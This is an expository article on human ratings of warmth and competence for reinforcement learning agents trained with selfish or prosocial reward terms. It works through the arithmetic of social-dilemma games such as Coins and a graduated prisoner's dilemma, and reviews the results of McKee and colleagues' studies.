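# How people judge artificial agents trained with prosocial reward terms

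## Prosocial rewards and the judgments people make of agents

A prosocial reward term is a part of the reward used to train an artificial agent by reinforcement learning that depends on how well other players do, or on how equal the players' outcomes are. Machine learning researchers add such terms to get agents to cooperate, and they tend to name the resulting agents after human virtues or motives, such as "prosocial", "altruistic", "empathetic" or "inequity-averse". In a smaller set of experiments, people have played with such agents, or read about them, and then rated how warm, competent, fair or likeable the agents were, using questionnaires that mostly come from social psychology.

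### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (often an image of the part of the game board around it), takes an action, such as moving left, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The algorithm tries to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with distant rewards counting slightly less than near ones.

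The designer chooses the reward and the training partners, which in self-play are copies of the agent or of a related model. The agent then learns a policy over millions of steps. Once training ends, the policy alone determines the agent's moves. A person playing with the agent sees those moves but not the reward formula used in training.

Rewarding each agent for its own score works well when one player's gain is another's loss, but much less well when the players could also help each other.

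### Mixed-motive games

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, follow the economist Thomas Schelling in sorting games by how the players' interests line up. In Go the interests conflict completely; in the cooperative card game Hanabi they coincide. In a mixed-motive game they partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, set up with these payoffs (player 1's comes first in each cell):

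| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.2, 1.2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gains 0.2 by defecting whatever player 2 does, scoring 1.2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −0.2 against a defector. Player 2 faces the same choice, so two players who each look after their own score both score 0, although both could have had 1. A mixed-motive game is a social dilemma when each player scores higher by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do it. When Kong and colleagues let ordinary self-interested learners play the game repeatedly, the learners settled on defection and a reward of 0.

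Much of the research uses larger games with the same structure. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two such games. In one of them, Cleanup, five players collect apples worth one point each. The apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. Each player does best by collecting apples while the others clean, but if all five do this, no apples grow.

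### Adding other players' rewards

One remedy is to change what the agent learns to maximise. The simplest version appears in Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*:

total reward = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

The designer sets the weight α. At 0 the agent is "selfish", at 0.5 it is "fully prosocial", and at 1 it is "selfless". In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with α at 0.5 gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection, and 0.5 (the average of 1.2 and −0.2) when only one player cooperates. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the partner does. With these payoffs, the same is true for any α above one seventh.

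A prosocial reward term changes how an agent values the results of a game, but not the game's rules. McKee and colleagues describe this using two terms from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. The "given matrix" contains the payoffs set by the rules, and the "effective matrix" contains the payoffs as a particular player values them. Their reward term, social value orientation (SVO), expresses the weight on others' outcomes as an angle, with 0° for a selfish agent and 45° for one that weighs its own and others' outcomes equally.

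This work aimed at cooperation among machines. Peysakhovich and Lerer also argued for prosocial rewards on grounds of self-interest. In their Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together earn 2 each, a player who forages earns 1 regardless, and a lone hunter earns less than the forager. A little doubt about the partner makes foraging the safer choice, and foraging gives the partner reason to doubt in turn. If a lone hunter earns little enough, pairs of selfish learners drift towards both foraging, which leaves them worse off than hunting together. Making one of the two agents prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, and it could raise that agent's own payoff in the long run. So a designer who cares only about one agent's score may still have reason to give it a prosocial reward. Hughes and colleagues aimed more broadly to explain how groups keep up cooperation at all. Both teams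 judged success by what the agents earned and how they behaved towards one another, and did not consider whether a human would find them pleasant to play with.

### Where the virtue names come from

Several prosocial reward terms take both their names and their mathematics from research on people. Hughes and colleagues took inequity aversion from a model that economists had built to describe how people behave in laboratory games. The term subtracts reward from an agent that has more or less than the others, and they colloquially describe its two halves as reductionist models of guilt and envy. Social value orientation (SVO) was a psychological measure of people before it became a setting in a training program. These names summarise observed behaviour in people, but in machines they describe what the designer put in, before anyone has seen how the agent behaves.

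The social influence term of Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives an agent reward for changing what other agents do, regardless of whether they benefit, so it is not a prosocial reward term in the strict sense. It raised collective scores in Cleanup, but Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way.

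"Empathy" has at least two meanings in this literature. In Kong and colleagues' method, an agent gives away part of its reward, and a co-player gets a larger share the more its action has just helped the agent. Most people would probably call that gratitude or reciprocity. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) use "empathetic influence" for a term that adds the other players' average outcome to the agent's own reward, and they liken it to Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward.

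Mohamed and colleagues also point out that most such terms leave out cognitive empathy. Psychologists distinguish this, working out how another person is doing, from motivational empathy, caring about how they are doing. The usual reward terms model only motivational empathy because the training program gives the agent everyone else's rewards as numbers, so the agent has nothing to work out.

### Warmth and competence

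When people meet a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger means them good or ill, and whether the stranger can act on that intention. In their 2007 review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick call these two dimensions warmth and competence, and argue that they almost entirely account for how people characterise one another. Warmth includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, while competence includes intelligence, skill and efficacy. They summarise work from the psychologist Bogdan Wojciszke's laboratory in which the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour.

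Warmth affects how people judge other people more than competence does. People judge warmth sooner, and it determines whether their overall impression is good or bad, while competence affects how strongly good or bad it is. A reputation for warmth is also easier to lose than one for competence. One mean act can undo it, because observers attribute mean acts to character but kind acts to politeness or circumstance, whereas a reputation for competence survives a few blunders. If the same holds for machines, one attempt by an agent to take a participant's points might outweigh a good deal of earlier restraint.

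The theory also makes a causal claim. *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002), which first stated the theory, proposed that status predicts high competence and competition predicts low warmth. The evidence Fiske and colleagues gathered fits this, though unevenly. Perceived competition and perceived warmth correlated at −0.52 on average across social groups, but at only −0.27 across individual raters. Status and competence correlated at 0.94 across groups and 0.77 across individuals, in data from 19 nations. Some experimental evidence also supports the claim, since people randomly assigned to compete came to dislike each other, and people assigned to cooperate came to like each other. This result is a reason for caution with games, because the assigned positions alone changed how much people liked each other, though they had done nothing to deserve those positions.

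McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, applied the model to AI systems in nine studies with 3,300 participants. They attribute perceived warmth to covariation of interests, the degree to which two parties gain and lose together, and participants rated systems as warmer when the systems' goals aligned with human interests. Because it is unclear what social status would mean for software, the researchers also considered autonomy as a possible cause of perceived competence, and found that people saw systems that operate without human direction as more competent.

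In one of the nine studies, participants brought up warmth without being prompted by a questionnaire. The 99 participants wrote down their impressions of products such as virtual assistants and recommender systems in their own words. An automated dictionary count classed 9.4% of the content as related to warmth and 10.7% as related to competence, more than it found for other common dimensions of impressions.

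In the experiments in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2024), participants finished a round with a co-player and then rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" it was, each on a five-point scale. The warmth score is the average of the first two ratings, and the competence score is the average of the last two.

A high warmth score means that the participant thought the agent meant well. It doesn't show that the participant thought the agent was fair, empathetic or prosocial, because none of those four words measures these virtues directly. Research on human players suggests that the two kinds of judgment can differ. *Warmth Centrality in Social Cognitive Networks of Fairness Reputation Across Players* examined reputations in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept, and in the ultimatum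 game, where the other may refuse. For the players who divided the money, warmth was closely associated with fairness, trustworthiness and cooperation but only weakly with altruism. The proposed explanation is that observers suspected a strategic motive, such as looking after one's reputation.

### Reward, behaviour, own payoff and judgment

A finding that people rated a prosocial agent as warm involves four separate things that may not match: the reward used in training, the behaviour that training produced, the participant's own payoff, and the participant's judgment.

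A prosocial reward does not guarantee prosocial behaviour. In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in which every agent had the same social value orientation (SVO). In Cleanup, the selfish populations ended with a mean collective score of −9.9. The "prosocial" populations, at 45°, reached 1.1 and also hardly learned to keep the water clean. Only the "altruistic" populations, at 90°, did well, scoring 563.8, but a small part of the population received the rewards.

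Mohamed and colleagues report starker cases. In their version of Cleanup, five agents with the "empathetic" term and access to one another's true rewards gathered 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. In Commons Harvest, a game in which players must avoid exhausting a shared stock of apples, agents trained with a penalty for inequality either almost stopped harvesting or shot penalty beams at one another, for a collective score of −1,935. An observer who did not know the name of the reward would probably not have described the behavior as fair.

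An agent's behaviour and the participant's own payoff are hard to separate for a different reason, which is that participants usually earn more with a kind co-player. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a participant earns exactly 1.2 points more with an agent that always cooperates than with one that always defects, whichever move the participant makes. If participants rate the cooperator as warmer, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether they are judging its intentions or are pleased about the extra points.

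People can be confident about a stranger's warmth and still be wrong. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2025), in *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation*, had 279 people hold three-minute video conversations in small groups and rate one another. The warmth ratings did not match the rated people's self-reported SVO or predict how much money those people later passed to a partner in a trust task. Raters still preferred partners who had seemed warm, and they gave the partners they had chosen 6.98 units of money on average, against 4.49 for the others. Self-reports are an imperfect standard, and three minutes of small talk reveal little about generosity. Agents may be easier to judge than strangers on a video call, because a participant in a game at least watches the agent make choices that leave somebody worse off.

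For the experiments with artificial agents, the first question is whether people credit the agent with the virtue in its name or only with something more general, such as meaning well. The second is whether that credit depends on the reward. Participants do not see the reward, so it can affect their judgment only through the agent's behaviour, their own earnings, or what the experimenter tells them about the agent. Ratings that rise and fall with the prosocial term while the participant's own payoff stays the same would be good evidence that the credit depends on the reward.

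## Coins: agents with a selfish or a prosocial orientation

McKee and colleagues ran three studies in which a total of 501 people played a game called Coins with artificial agents and then rated them. Some agents had learned from a selfish reward and others from a prosocial one, and the researchers varied the agents' skill separately. The studies can therefore test whether changing the reward changes how warm people find an agent. Any such change is harder to explain, because participants also lose fewer points when they play with a prosocial agent.

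### The game

Coins is a social dilemma for two players, who move around a small room on a grid. Each player has a colour, and coins in the two colours appear at random. A player picks up a coin by stepping on it and earns 1 point, whatever its colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

A player who cares only about their own points should pick up every coin within reach. But each coin they take of the other player's colour lowers the pair's joint score by 1. Participants played one-minute rounds in a room of 11 by 11 cells. At the rate the researchers set, about 18 coins appear in a round, half in each colour. Two players who keep to their own colours can earn up to 9 points each. If each instead picks up nine coins regardless of colour, each gains 9 points, loses about 9 from the other's pickups, and ends near 0.

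A round of Coins shows an observer more than a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which reveals only whether the other player cooperated. A round of Coins has 300 steps, and a player can move quickly or slowly, walk past a coin, or cross the room to get it. McKee and colleagues expected this behavior to let people work out both what a player was trying to do and how good it was at doing it, which correspond roughly to warmth and competence.

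### Two rewards and two levels of skill

The prosocial reward term in these studies is SVO, with θ as the angle:

reward = own points × cos θ + average of the other players' points × sin θ

Coins has only one other player, so the average is just that player's points. McKee and colleagues used two angles, 0° for the selfish agents and 45° for the prosocial ones. At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the other player's points drop out. At 45° both are about 0.71. The two kinds of coin then have these values for the agent that picks them up:

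| Coin | Agent's points | Other player's points | Reward at 0° | Reward at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Other player's colour | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.71 |

The selfish agent gets the same reward for coins of either colour. It gains nothing from the other player's loss, but it has no reason to avoid causing it. For the prosocial agent, taking a coin in the other player's colour is worse than taking none. The reward for such a coin turns negative at about 27°, so many angles other than 45° would also have discouraged the agent from taking it. The prosocial agent also gets 0.71 whenever the other player picks up a coin in that player's own colour, which gives it a further reason to leave those coins for the other player.

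The 2020 work that introduced SVO as a reward term used a different formula, which penalised an agent when the split of points between it and the others differed from the target angle. At 45°, the newer formula is Peysakhovich and Lerer's "fully prosocial" reward multiplied by a constant, which does not change which policy is best.

The agents trained in self-play for 50 million steps. The selfish ones quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid the other player's colour, and their joint score stayed around zero, as expected from the arithmetic above. The prosocial ones learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their joint score rose. The researchers checked that the prosocial agents had learned to cooperate before bringing in participants, which was important because agents with the same 45° orientation had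 hardly learned to cooperate in Cleanup.

To vary skill, the researchers borrowed the "trembling hand" from game theory, where it represents a player who sometimes makes a move by mistake. For half of the agents, each chosen move had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. An agent in Coins has five possible moves (up, down, left, right and staying put), so if all five are equally likely, a trembling agent still makes the move it chose about 60% of the time. The researchers added the random moves only after training, so a steady agent and a trembling agent with the same angle had learned from the same reward and differed only in how reliably they carried out what they had learned.

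Combining the two angles with the two skill levels gives four agents. McKee and colleagues predicted that the angle would determine how warm each agent seemed and that the random moves would determine how competent it seemed.

### What participants did and what they knew

Study 1 had 101 participants, who first practised alone and then played 12 rounds, three with each of the four agents. They earned 10 cents for every point. Each agent kept the same colour throughout, so participants could recognise it when they met it again. After every round, they answered questions such as "How warm was your co-player from that round?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), according to the 2022 conference version by McKee and colleagues. Study 2 had the same design, with 99 new participants and different payoffs. In Study 3, each of 301 participants played one round with a single agent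 and rated it.

All the participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The game's interface labeled the agents "co-player A" and "co-player B". A strip at the top of the screen listed the three most recent coin pickups, but participants saw no running total of their score.

McKee and colleagues describe no step in which participants learned how an agent had been rewarded, but players in the same team's prisoner's dilemma experiment did learn what the agent valued.

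McKee and colleagues do not state in the text whether they told participants that the co-players were artificial. At least one participant, who wrote about "downloading the code for this program and erasing this character", seems to have believed they were. Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in a trust game with 400 US residents. Participants trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when the partner was low in warmth. If something similar applies in Coins, participants could judge a selfish co-player differently depending on whether they think it is a machine or a person. But every participant met agents with the same kind of label, so these beliefs can't explain why some co-players seemed so much warmer than others.

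### The ratings

The prosocial agents seemed much warmer than the selfish ones. These are the average ratings in the first two studies, where each row averages over two of the four agents:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Warmth** | | |
| Prosocial agents | 3.52 | 3.48 |
| Selfish agents | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Trembling agents | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Steady agents | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| **Competence** | | |
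| Prosocial agents | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| Selfish agents | 3.42 | 3.35 |
| Trembling agents | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Steady agents | 3.53 | 3.49 |

In Study 3, the prosocial agents averaged 3.14 for warmth and the selfish ones 1.79. In every study, participants rated the selfish agents between "not at all" and "slightly" warm and the prosocial agents between "somewhat" and "moderately" warm, well below the top of the scale. The prosocial agents' ratings are reasonable given the Study 1 payoffs, under which participants gained nothing when an agent picked up a coin in its own colour, and the agent helped them only by leaving participants' coins alone.

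Study 3 is the hardest test of the three, because each participant judged a single agent after one minute of play. The warmth gap shrank from about 1.7 points to 1.35 but remained large. Participants also rated steady agents as more competent than trembling ones in all three studies, as the researchers had predicted. The competence gap was only about half a point in Studies 1 and 2, less than a third of the warmth gap.

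Participants were fairly consistent when they rated the same agent three times. McKee and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when a person's repeated ratings agree perfectly. It was 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent" in Study 1, and 0.70 and 0.53 in Study 2. People seem to have rated warmth more consistently than competence, but because the coins are random, an agent's success also varies more from round to round than its tendency to take other people's coins.

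Participants gave nearly the same answers to the two warmth items, "warm" and "well-intentioned". The items' combined reliability was 0.93 in Study 1 and 0.92 in Study 2. Their average is therefore a dependable measure, but the ratings can't be used to distinguish participants who found an agent pleasant from those who thought it had good intentions. A participant could find a slow, harmless co-player pleasant without thinking it meant to be harmless.

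### Random moves and warmth

The random moves affected warmth as well as competence, which McKee and colleagues had not predicted. On average, agents that made random moves seemed warmer than those that did not, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.24 in Study 2. These averages understate the effect, because random moves raised warmth ratings for one kind of agent and lowered them for the other. The interaction between the angle and the random moves was statistically significant in all three studies.

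Approximate ratings for the four separate agents follow from the published averages and test statistics, here rounded to the nearest 0.05:

| Warmth (approximate) | Steady | Trembling |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, Study 1 | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Selfish, Study 2 | 1.35 | 2.20 |
| Prosocial, Study 1 | 3.65 | 3.40 |
| Prosocial, Study 2 | 3.65 | 3.30 |

The test statistics give the size of the interaction, but its direction has to be inferred from the spread of the ratings. In both studies, ratings were more spread out for the steady agents, which would fit if participants rated the steady selfish and steady prosocial agents further apart than the trembling ones.

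Random moves thus made the selfish agent seem considerably warmer and the prosocial agent slightly colder. The agents' behaviour can explain both changes. When McKee and colleagues tested the agents without human players, random moves reduced the number of coins that both kinds of agent collected. A selfish agent that collects fewer coins also takes fewer of the participant's. Random moves also made the prosocial agents less careful about colour, since an agent that sometimes moves at random will sometimes step on a coin it would otherwise have avoided.

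This result separates reward from judgment more cleanly than any other in the three studies. The steady and trembling selfish agents had the same reward and had learned in the same way, but participants rated the trembling one 0.6 to 0.85 points warmer, so they weren't responding to the reward as such. The result doesn't show whether they were responding to the agent's behaviour or to their own payoff, because participants also lose fewer points when a selfish co-player trembles.

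Participants found a selfish agent warmer when random moves kept it from reaching their coin. This also bears on whether they were judging intentions, since someone who understood the agent's goal should find it no better-intentioned than an agent that succeeded. The difference suggests either that participants gave weight to the outcome or that the random moves made the agent's goal hard to see.

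Random moves made the selfish agent seem warmer and the prosocial agent seem less warm, which fits the number of coins that each agent took from the participant. Compensation, the tendency to see an incompetent partner as especially warm, may also have contributed, and McKee and colleagues mention it as a topic for later studies. But compensation alone should have raised the prosocial agent's warmth rating too, since the rating had room to rise on the five-point scale.

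### Why the prosocial agents seemed less competent

Participants in Studies 1 and 2 rated the selfish agents about 0.3 points more competent than the prosocial ones. This is odd if competence is defined as the ability to carry out one's aims, because the steady prosocial agent did what its reward favoured by collecting its own coins and leaving the others.

Participants may have judged prosocial agents less competent because they assumed that every player was after points. The prosocial agents did collect fewer coins in training, and an observer who sees a player walk past a coin worth a point might conclude that it missed an opportunity. One participant wrote that a prosocial co-player "wasn't very smart". McKee and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have contributed by stressing competition and so leading participants to treat selfishness as a skill.

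If that's right, many participants saw the prosocial agents as harmless or pleasant but didn't fully credit them with a prosocial aim. Anyone who thought the agent was trying to spare them would have had to conclude that it did so rather well. The evidence is indirect, and the difference in competence is small and could have come from a minority of participants who judged by coins alone while everyone else saw no difference.

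### When taking a coin no longer cost the other player points

In Study 2, McKee and colleagues added 2 points to both players' payoffs for every coin collected. The player who collected a coin earned 3 points, whatever its colour. The other player received 2 points if the coin was the collector's colour and nothing if it was the other player's colour. The researchers did this because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, and they wanted to remove losses from the game before asking participants to choose whether to keep a partner.

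The researchers describe the dilemma as unchanged because they raised all the payoffs equally. This is true as long as somebody picks up every coin. If the participant would otherwise have collected their own coin, the co-player still gains 1 point by taking it, and the participant still ends up 3 points worse off. But if nobody else would have reached the coin in time, the participant loses 2 points when the co-player takes it in Study 1 and none in Study 2.

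The change also turned some neutral acts into favours. Suppose that a co-player picks up ten coins in a round. A steady prosocial agent takes ten in its own colour, and a selfish agent takes about five of each. Participants earned 10 cents per point in Study 1 and 2 cents in Study 2, so the direct effects on a participant are:

| Co-player's ten coins | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial: all in its own colour | 0 points ($0) | +20 points (+$0.40) |
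| Selfish: five in each colour | −10 points (−$1.00) | +10 points (+$0.20) |
| Difference | 10 points ($1.00) | 10 points ($0.20) |

In Study 2, the selfish agent's pickups added to the participant's score. The prosocial agent, which had only avoided doing harm in Study 1, now gave the participant points with every coin it collected. The direct monetary difference between the two agents fell by four-fifths, yet their average warmth ratings barely changed, going from 3.52 to 3.48 for prosocial agents and from 1.75 to 1.79 for selfish agents.

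Warmth ratings therefore did not simply follow the points or money that participants received through the co-player's moves. The selfish agents in Study 2 were rated about half as warm as the prosocial agents in Study 1, even though the selfish agents' pickups earned participants something and the prosocial agents' pickups earned them nothing. The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the idea that warmth comes from covariation of interests. On that account, a selfish co-player in Study 2 should have seemed warmer, because participants gained from about half of the coins it picked up for itself.

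In both studies, a participant was 2 points better off when the co-player picked up a coin of its own colour than when it picked up one of the participant's colour. The agents presumably also behaved the same way in both, since a trained policy doesn't change when the experimenter alters the payoffs. Participants may have judged an agent by how it treated them compared with how it could have treated them.

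Participants may also have thought of the coins as property. The colours make this easy to do, and one participant wrote "I stole some of their coins because it was easy". A person who sees a coin as theirs could resent a co-player for taking it, whether they lose 2 points or only the chance to pick it up. If so, the ratings would depend mainly on whose coins were taken and little on the exact payoffs.

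Different people took part in the two studies, and each participant met all four agents, which weakens the comparison. Someone who meets two considerate players and two greedy ones may rate the first pair near the top of the scale and the second pair near the bottom, whatever the stakes. Study 3 helps because it kept the payoffs without losses but gave each participant a single agent. The selfish agents still averaged 1.79, as in Study 2, so they didn't seem cold because of comparison with kinder agents. The prosocial agents' average fell by about a third of a point. Perhaps they had benefited from the contrast with selfish agents in the earlier studies, or perhaps one minute is too short for people to notice what a player refrains from doing.

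None of this entirely rules out participants' own payoffs as an explanation. Within each study, participants could expect to do better with a prosocial co-player than with a selfish one. The published analyses of Study 1 use participants' scores to predict which agent they preferred, but don't test how well the scores predict judgments of warmth. A more decisive experiment would hold participants' earnings constant while varying the agent's behavior, for instance by compensating participants for any earnings they lost to a selfish co-player.

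### Which co-players participants preferred

Participants' ratings of the agents predicted their preferences better than their own scores did. In Studies 1 and 2 they compared two co-players after every second round, and in Study 3 they chose whether to play one more round with the same co-player or alone. The warmth and competence ratings together had an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.44 in Study 1, 0.50 in Study 2 and 0.24 in Study 3, compared with 0.36, 0.21 and 0.10 for the participant's score. Each extra point of warmth more than doubled the odds of choosing an agent in every study, and warmth still predicted preferences after the researchers controlled for score. Each extra point of competence lowered the odds by about a fifth in Studies 1 and 2 and made no clear difference in Study 3. Participants preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones, and of the two selfish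 agents they preferred the clumsy one. The comparison with score probably overstates the ratings' advantage somewhat. Participants never saw their total score, so they could hardly have based their preferences on its exact value, and in Study 2 the score also depended more on how many coins happened to appear, since every coin that either player picked up now added 2 points. Participants also rated the agents only minutes before stating their preferences, so someone who simply liked a co-player could have expressed this in both answers.

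### Guilt, anger and exploitation

At the end of each study, participants described their co-players in their own words. They remembered the agents well enough to describe them in 82% of cases in Study 1, 77% in Study 2 and 94% in Study 3, where there was only one agent to remember. McKee and colleagues scored the descriptions with an automated tool that measures how positive a text is. In all three studies, participants wrote more positively about agents they had rated as warmer. Competence ratings were less strongly linked to positive descriptions in Studies 2 and 3, and were not linked to them in Study 1.

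The researchers also quote six comments from Study 1, three about each kind of agent. The comments on selfish agents are angry. One participant felt that the co-player was "taunting me", and another called it "hateful and mean to me". A third described it as "very hostile and really just wanting to gain the most points possible". Wanting the most points is an accurate description of a reward at 0°, but "very hostile" is not. The selfish agent was indifferent to the participant's points, so it had no reason to prefer coins of either colour. Under the same formula, a hostile agent, at −45°, would get a reward of 0.71 for a coin in its own colour and 2.12 for one in the participant's, so it would pass over its own coins to take the participant's. At least some participants took indifference for malice, which is understandable because the agent kept taking their coins.

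The comments on prosocial agents are more varied. One participant called the red player "too nice" and wrote that it "made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another found its player "almost too cautious" and "easy to pick on". The participant who admitted to stealing coins from a co-player that wasn't very smart added "I feel kind of bad". This participant also noted that the co-player moved erratically, so it was probably the trembling prosocial agent. The three participants saw similar restraint but attributed it to niceness, caution and stupidity, and only niceness is close to prosociality. The researchers picked the six comments as illustrations, so they can't show how common any of these views was, but they do show that people can explain the same trained behaviour in quite different ways.

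McKee and colleagues point out that the guilt conflicts with the claim in *Algorithm exploitation*, a 2021 paper by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. The later paper *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people cooperate significantly less with AI agents than with other humans when they know which they are dealing with, but that this exploitation does not occur in every culture.

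The two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to. People report guilt after taking advantage of somebody, and two of the three comments about prosocial agents mention either taking coins or how easy it would have been. The claim about exploitation also rests on a comparison between human and artificial partners, and the Coins studies had no human partners. A participant might feel bad about taking the red player's coins and still take more than they would have taken from a person. The prosocial agents were also easy to exploit because they had trained only against copies of themselves, which had learned to leave their coins alone, so they had little chance to learn how to respond to a player who took advantage of them.

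Much depends on whether participants thought the red player was a person or a machine. The reluctance to cooperate with machines appears when people know they are playing with one. Participants who thought their co-player was another person recruited through Prolific, or who weren't sure, would have had an ordinary reason to feel guilty, because they would have believed they were taking somebody's money.

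## A prisoner's dilemma in which players are told what the agent values

In the last of the nine studies in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee and colleagues told 1,040 participants before the game began that they would play with an AI system, and described what it valued. In Coins, by contrast, participants had to infer what an agent valued from its moves, and some may not have known that it was a machine. Participants in the last study rated the agent before they had seen any of its moves and again after two rounds of play, which allows a comparison between judgments based only on a description and judgments made after also seeing the agent act.

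### The earlier studies

Studies 1 to 3 had 30 participants each and compared AI systems, such as a virtual assistant, with ordinary tools that have similar uses. Participants ascribed more intentions and goals to the AI systems and were more willing to thank them, but did not feel more grateful to them. In Study 4, people described consumer products in their own words, and Study 5 found that warmth and competence also came up often when people described software used in areas such as hiring and health care. In Study 6, 154 people rated how most Americans see 15 real systems. Each extra point of shared interests was associated with 0.42 more points of warmth, and each extra point of autonomy with 0.25 more points of competence. Status had a weaker association with competence, at 0.11 points. The journal later corrected a label in the caption of a chart showing these systems' ratings, which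 did not change the paper's conclusions.

### A reward described in a story

Study 6 found correlations, and someone who likes a product may well credit it with both good intentions and shared interests. In Study 7, McKee and colleagues varied how the reward was described. Each of 901 participants read a short story about a fictitious AI system called Rho. In one version Rho was "designed to find it rewarding to help a partner win games", and in another it was "designed to find it rewarding to win games against its opponents". Other versions put Rho in different roles, and a third of the versions gave no information about the reward.

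The description made little difference to participants' ratings of shared interests. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.31 when the reward was described as being for helping people and 3.15 when it was described as being for something else. The gap of 0.16 is about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings and accounts for roughly 1% of their variance.

McKee and colleagues then estimated how much the stories affected warmth through shared interests. Each extra point of shared interests went with 0.56 more points of warmth, and multiplying this by the 0.16-point difference in shared interests gives about 0.09. This matches their estimate of the indirect effect, which has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.18. The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the effect on shared interests is experimental, but the link between shared interests and warmth is again a correlation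 between two answers that the same person gave within a minute or so.

The questionnaire may explain both the small gap and the strong correlation. Of its eight items, the one that seems to measure shared interests had participants rate how "good for society" the system was. A program that plays to beat its opponents lowers their chances of winning, but few people would call it bad for society. "Good for society" is also close in meaning to "well-intentioned", which is half of the warmth score, so the two ratings would probably agree even if participants didn't consider whose interests the system shared. Study 7 is therefore weak evidence that covariation of interests causes warmth. Study 9 is better evidence because participants had money at stake and the agent's values concerned their own tokens.

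### The graduated prisoner's dilemma

The game comes from Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, who wanted people to choose how much to cooperate and not only whether to. Each player starts a round with 10 tokens and sends any whole number of them to the other player. In Study 9, every token sent became five tokens on arrival:

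tokens at the end of the round = 10 − tokens sent + 5 × tokens the other player sent

Suppose the participant sends 5 tokens and the agent sends 8. The participant keeps 5 and receives 40, for a total of 45. The agent keeps 2 and receives 25, for a total of 27.

A player loses each token they send, whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about their own total should send nothing. Two such players end the round with 10 tokens each, whereas two players who send everything end it with 50 each. A player who sends nothing to a partner who sends everything ends with 60 and leaves the partner with none. The game is therefore a social dilemma with eleven possible moves instead of the usual two. Participants played two rounds with the same agent and earned one cent per token.

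### How the researchers obtained a moderate agent

The agents in Study 9 had an SVO of 0°, 45° or 90°, which the paper calls low, moderate and high alignment with the participant's reward. Under the projection formula used for Coins, the 45° and 90° agents would have behaved identically in this game. An agent loses 1 for each token it sends and the other player gains 5, so under that formula each token changes the agent's reward by 5 × sin θ − cos θ. This is positive for any angle above about 11°, so an agent above that angle does best to send all 10 tokens, and one below it to send none.

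Study 9 used the older, penalty-based version of SVO, which McKee and colleagues had introduced in 2020:

reward = own tokens − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The actual angle describes how the two players' tokens are split. It is the arctangent of the other player's tokens divided by the agent's own, so it is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if both get the same, and 90° if the other player gets everything. The designer picks the target angle and the weight w. If the participant sends 5 tokens, for example, the agent can bring about these splits, among others:

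| Agent sends | Agent ends with | Participant ends with | Actual angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 5 | 8° |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 45° |
| 10 | 25 | 55 | 66° |

An agent with a target of 0° gets closest to it by sending nothing, and an agent with a target of 90° gets closest by sending all 10 tokens. The moderate agent, with a target of 45°, hits it exactly by sending 5. More generally, the players' totals are equal only if they send the same number of tokens, so the moderate agent does best by matching the participant.

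The weight has to be large for this to work. In 2020, the researchers used weights of 0.1 and 0.2 in games where an apple was worth one point. With a weight of 0.1 in the graduated prisoner's dilemma, the penalty could never exceed about 0.16, less than the value of a single token, and all three agents would have kept everything. In Study 9 the weight was 10,000, so each degree away from the target reduced the agent's reward by about 175 points, while a player could earn at most 60 tokens in a round. The agents' own tokens therefore had almost no effect on their reward except through the split.

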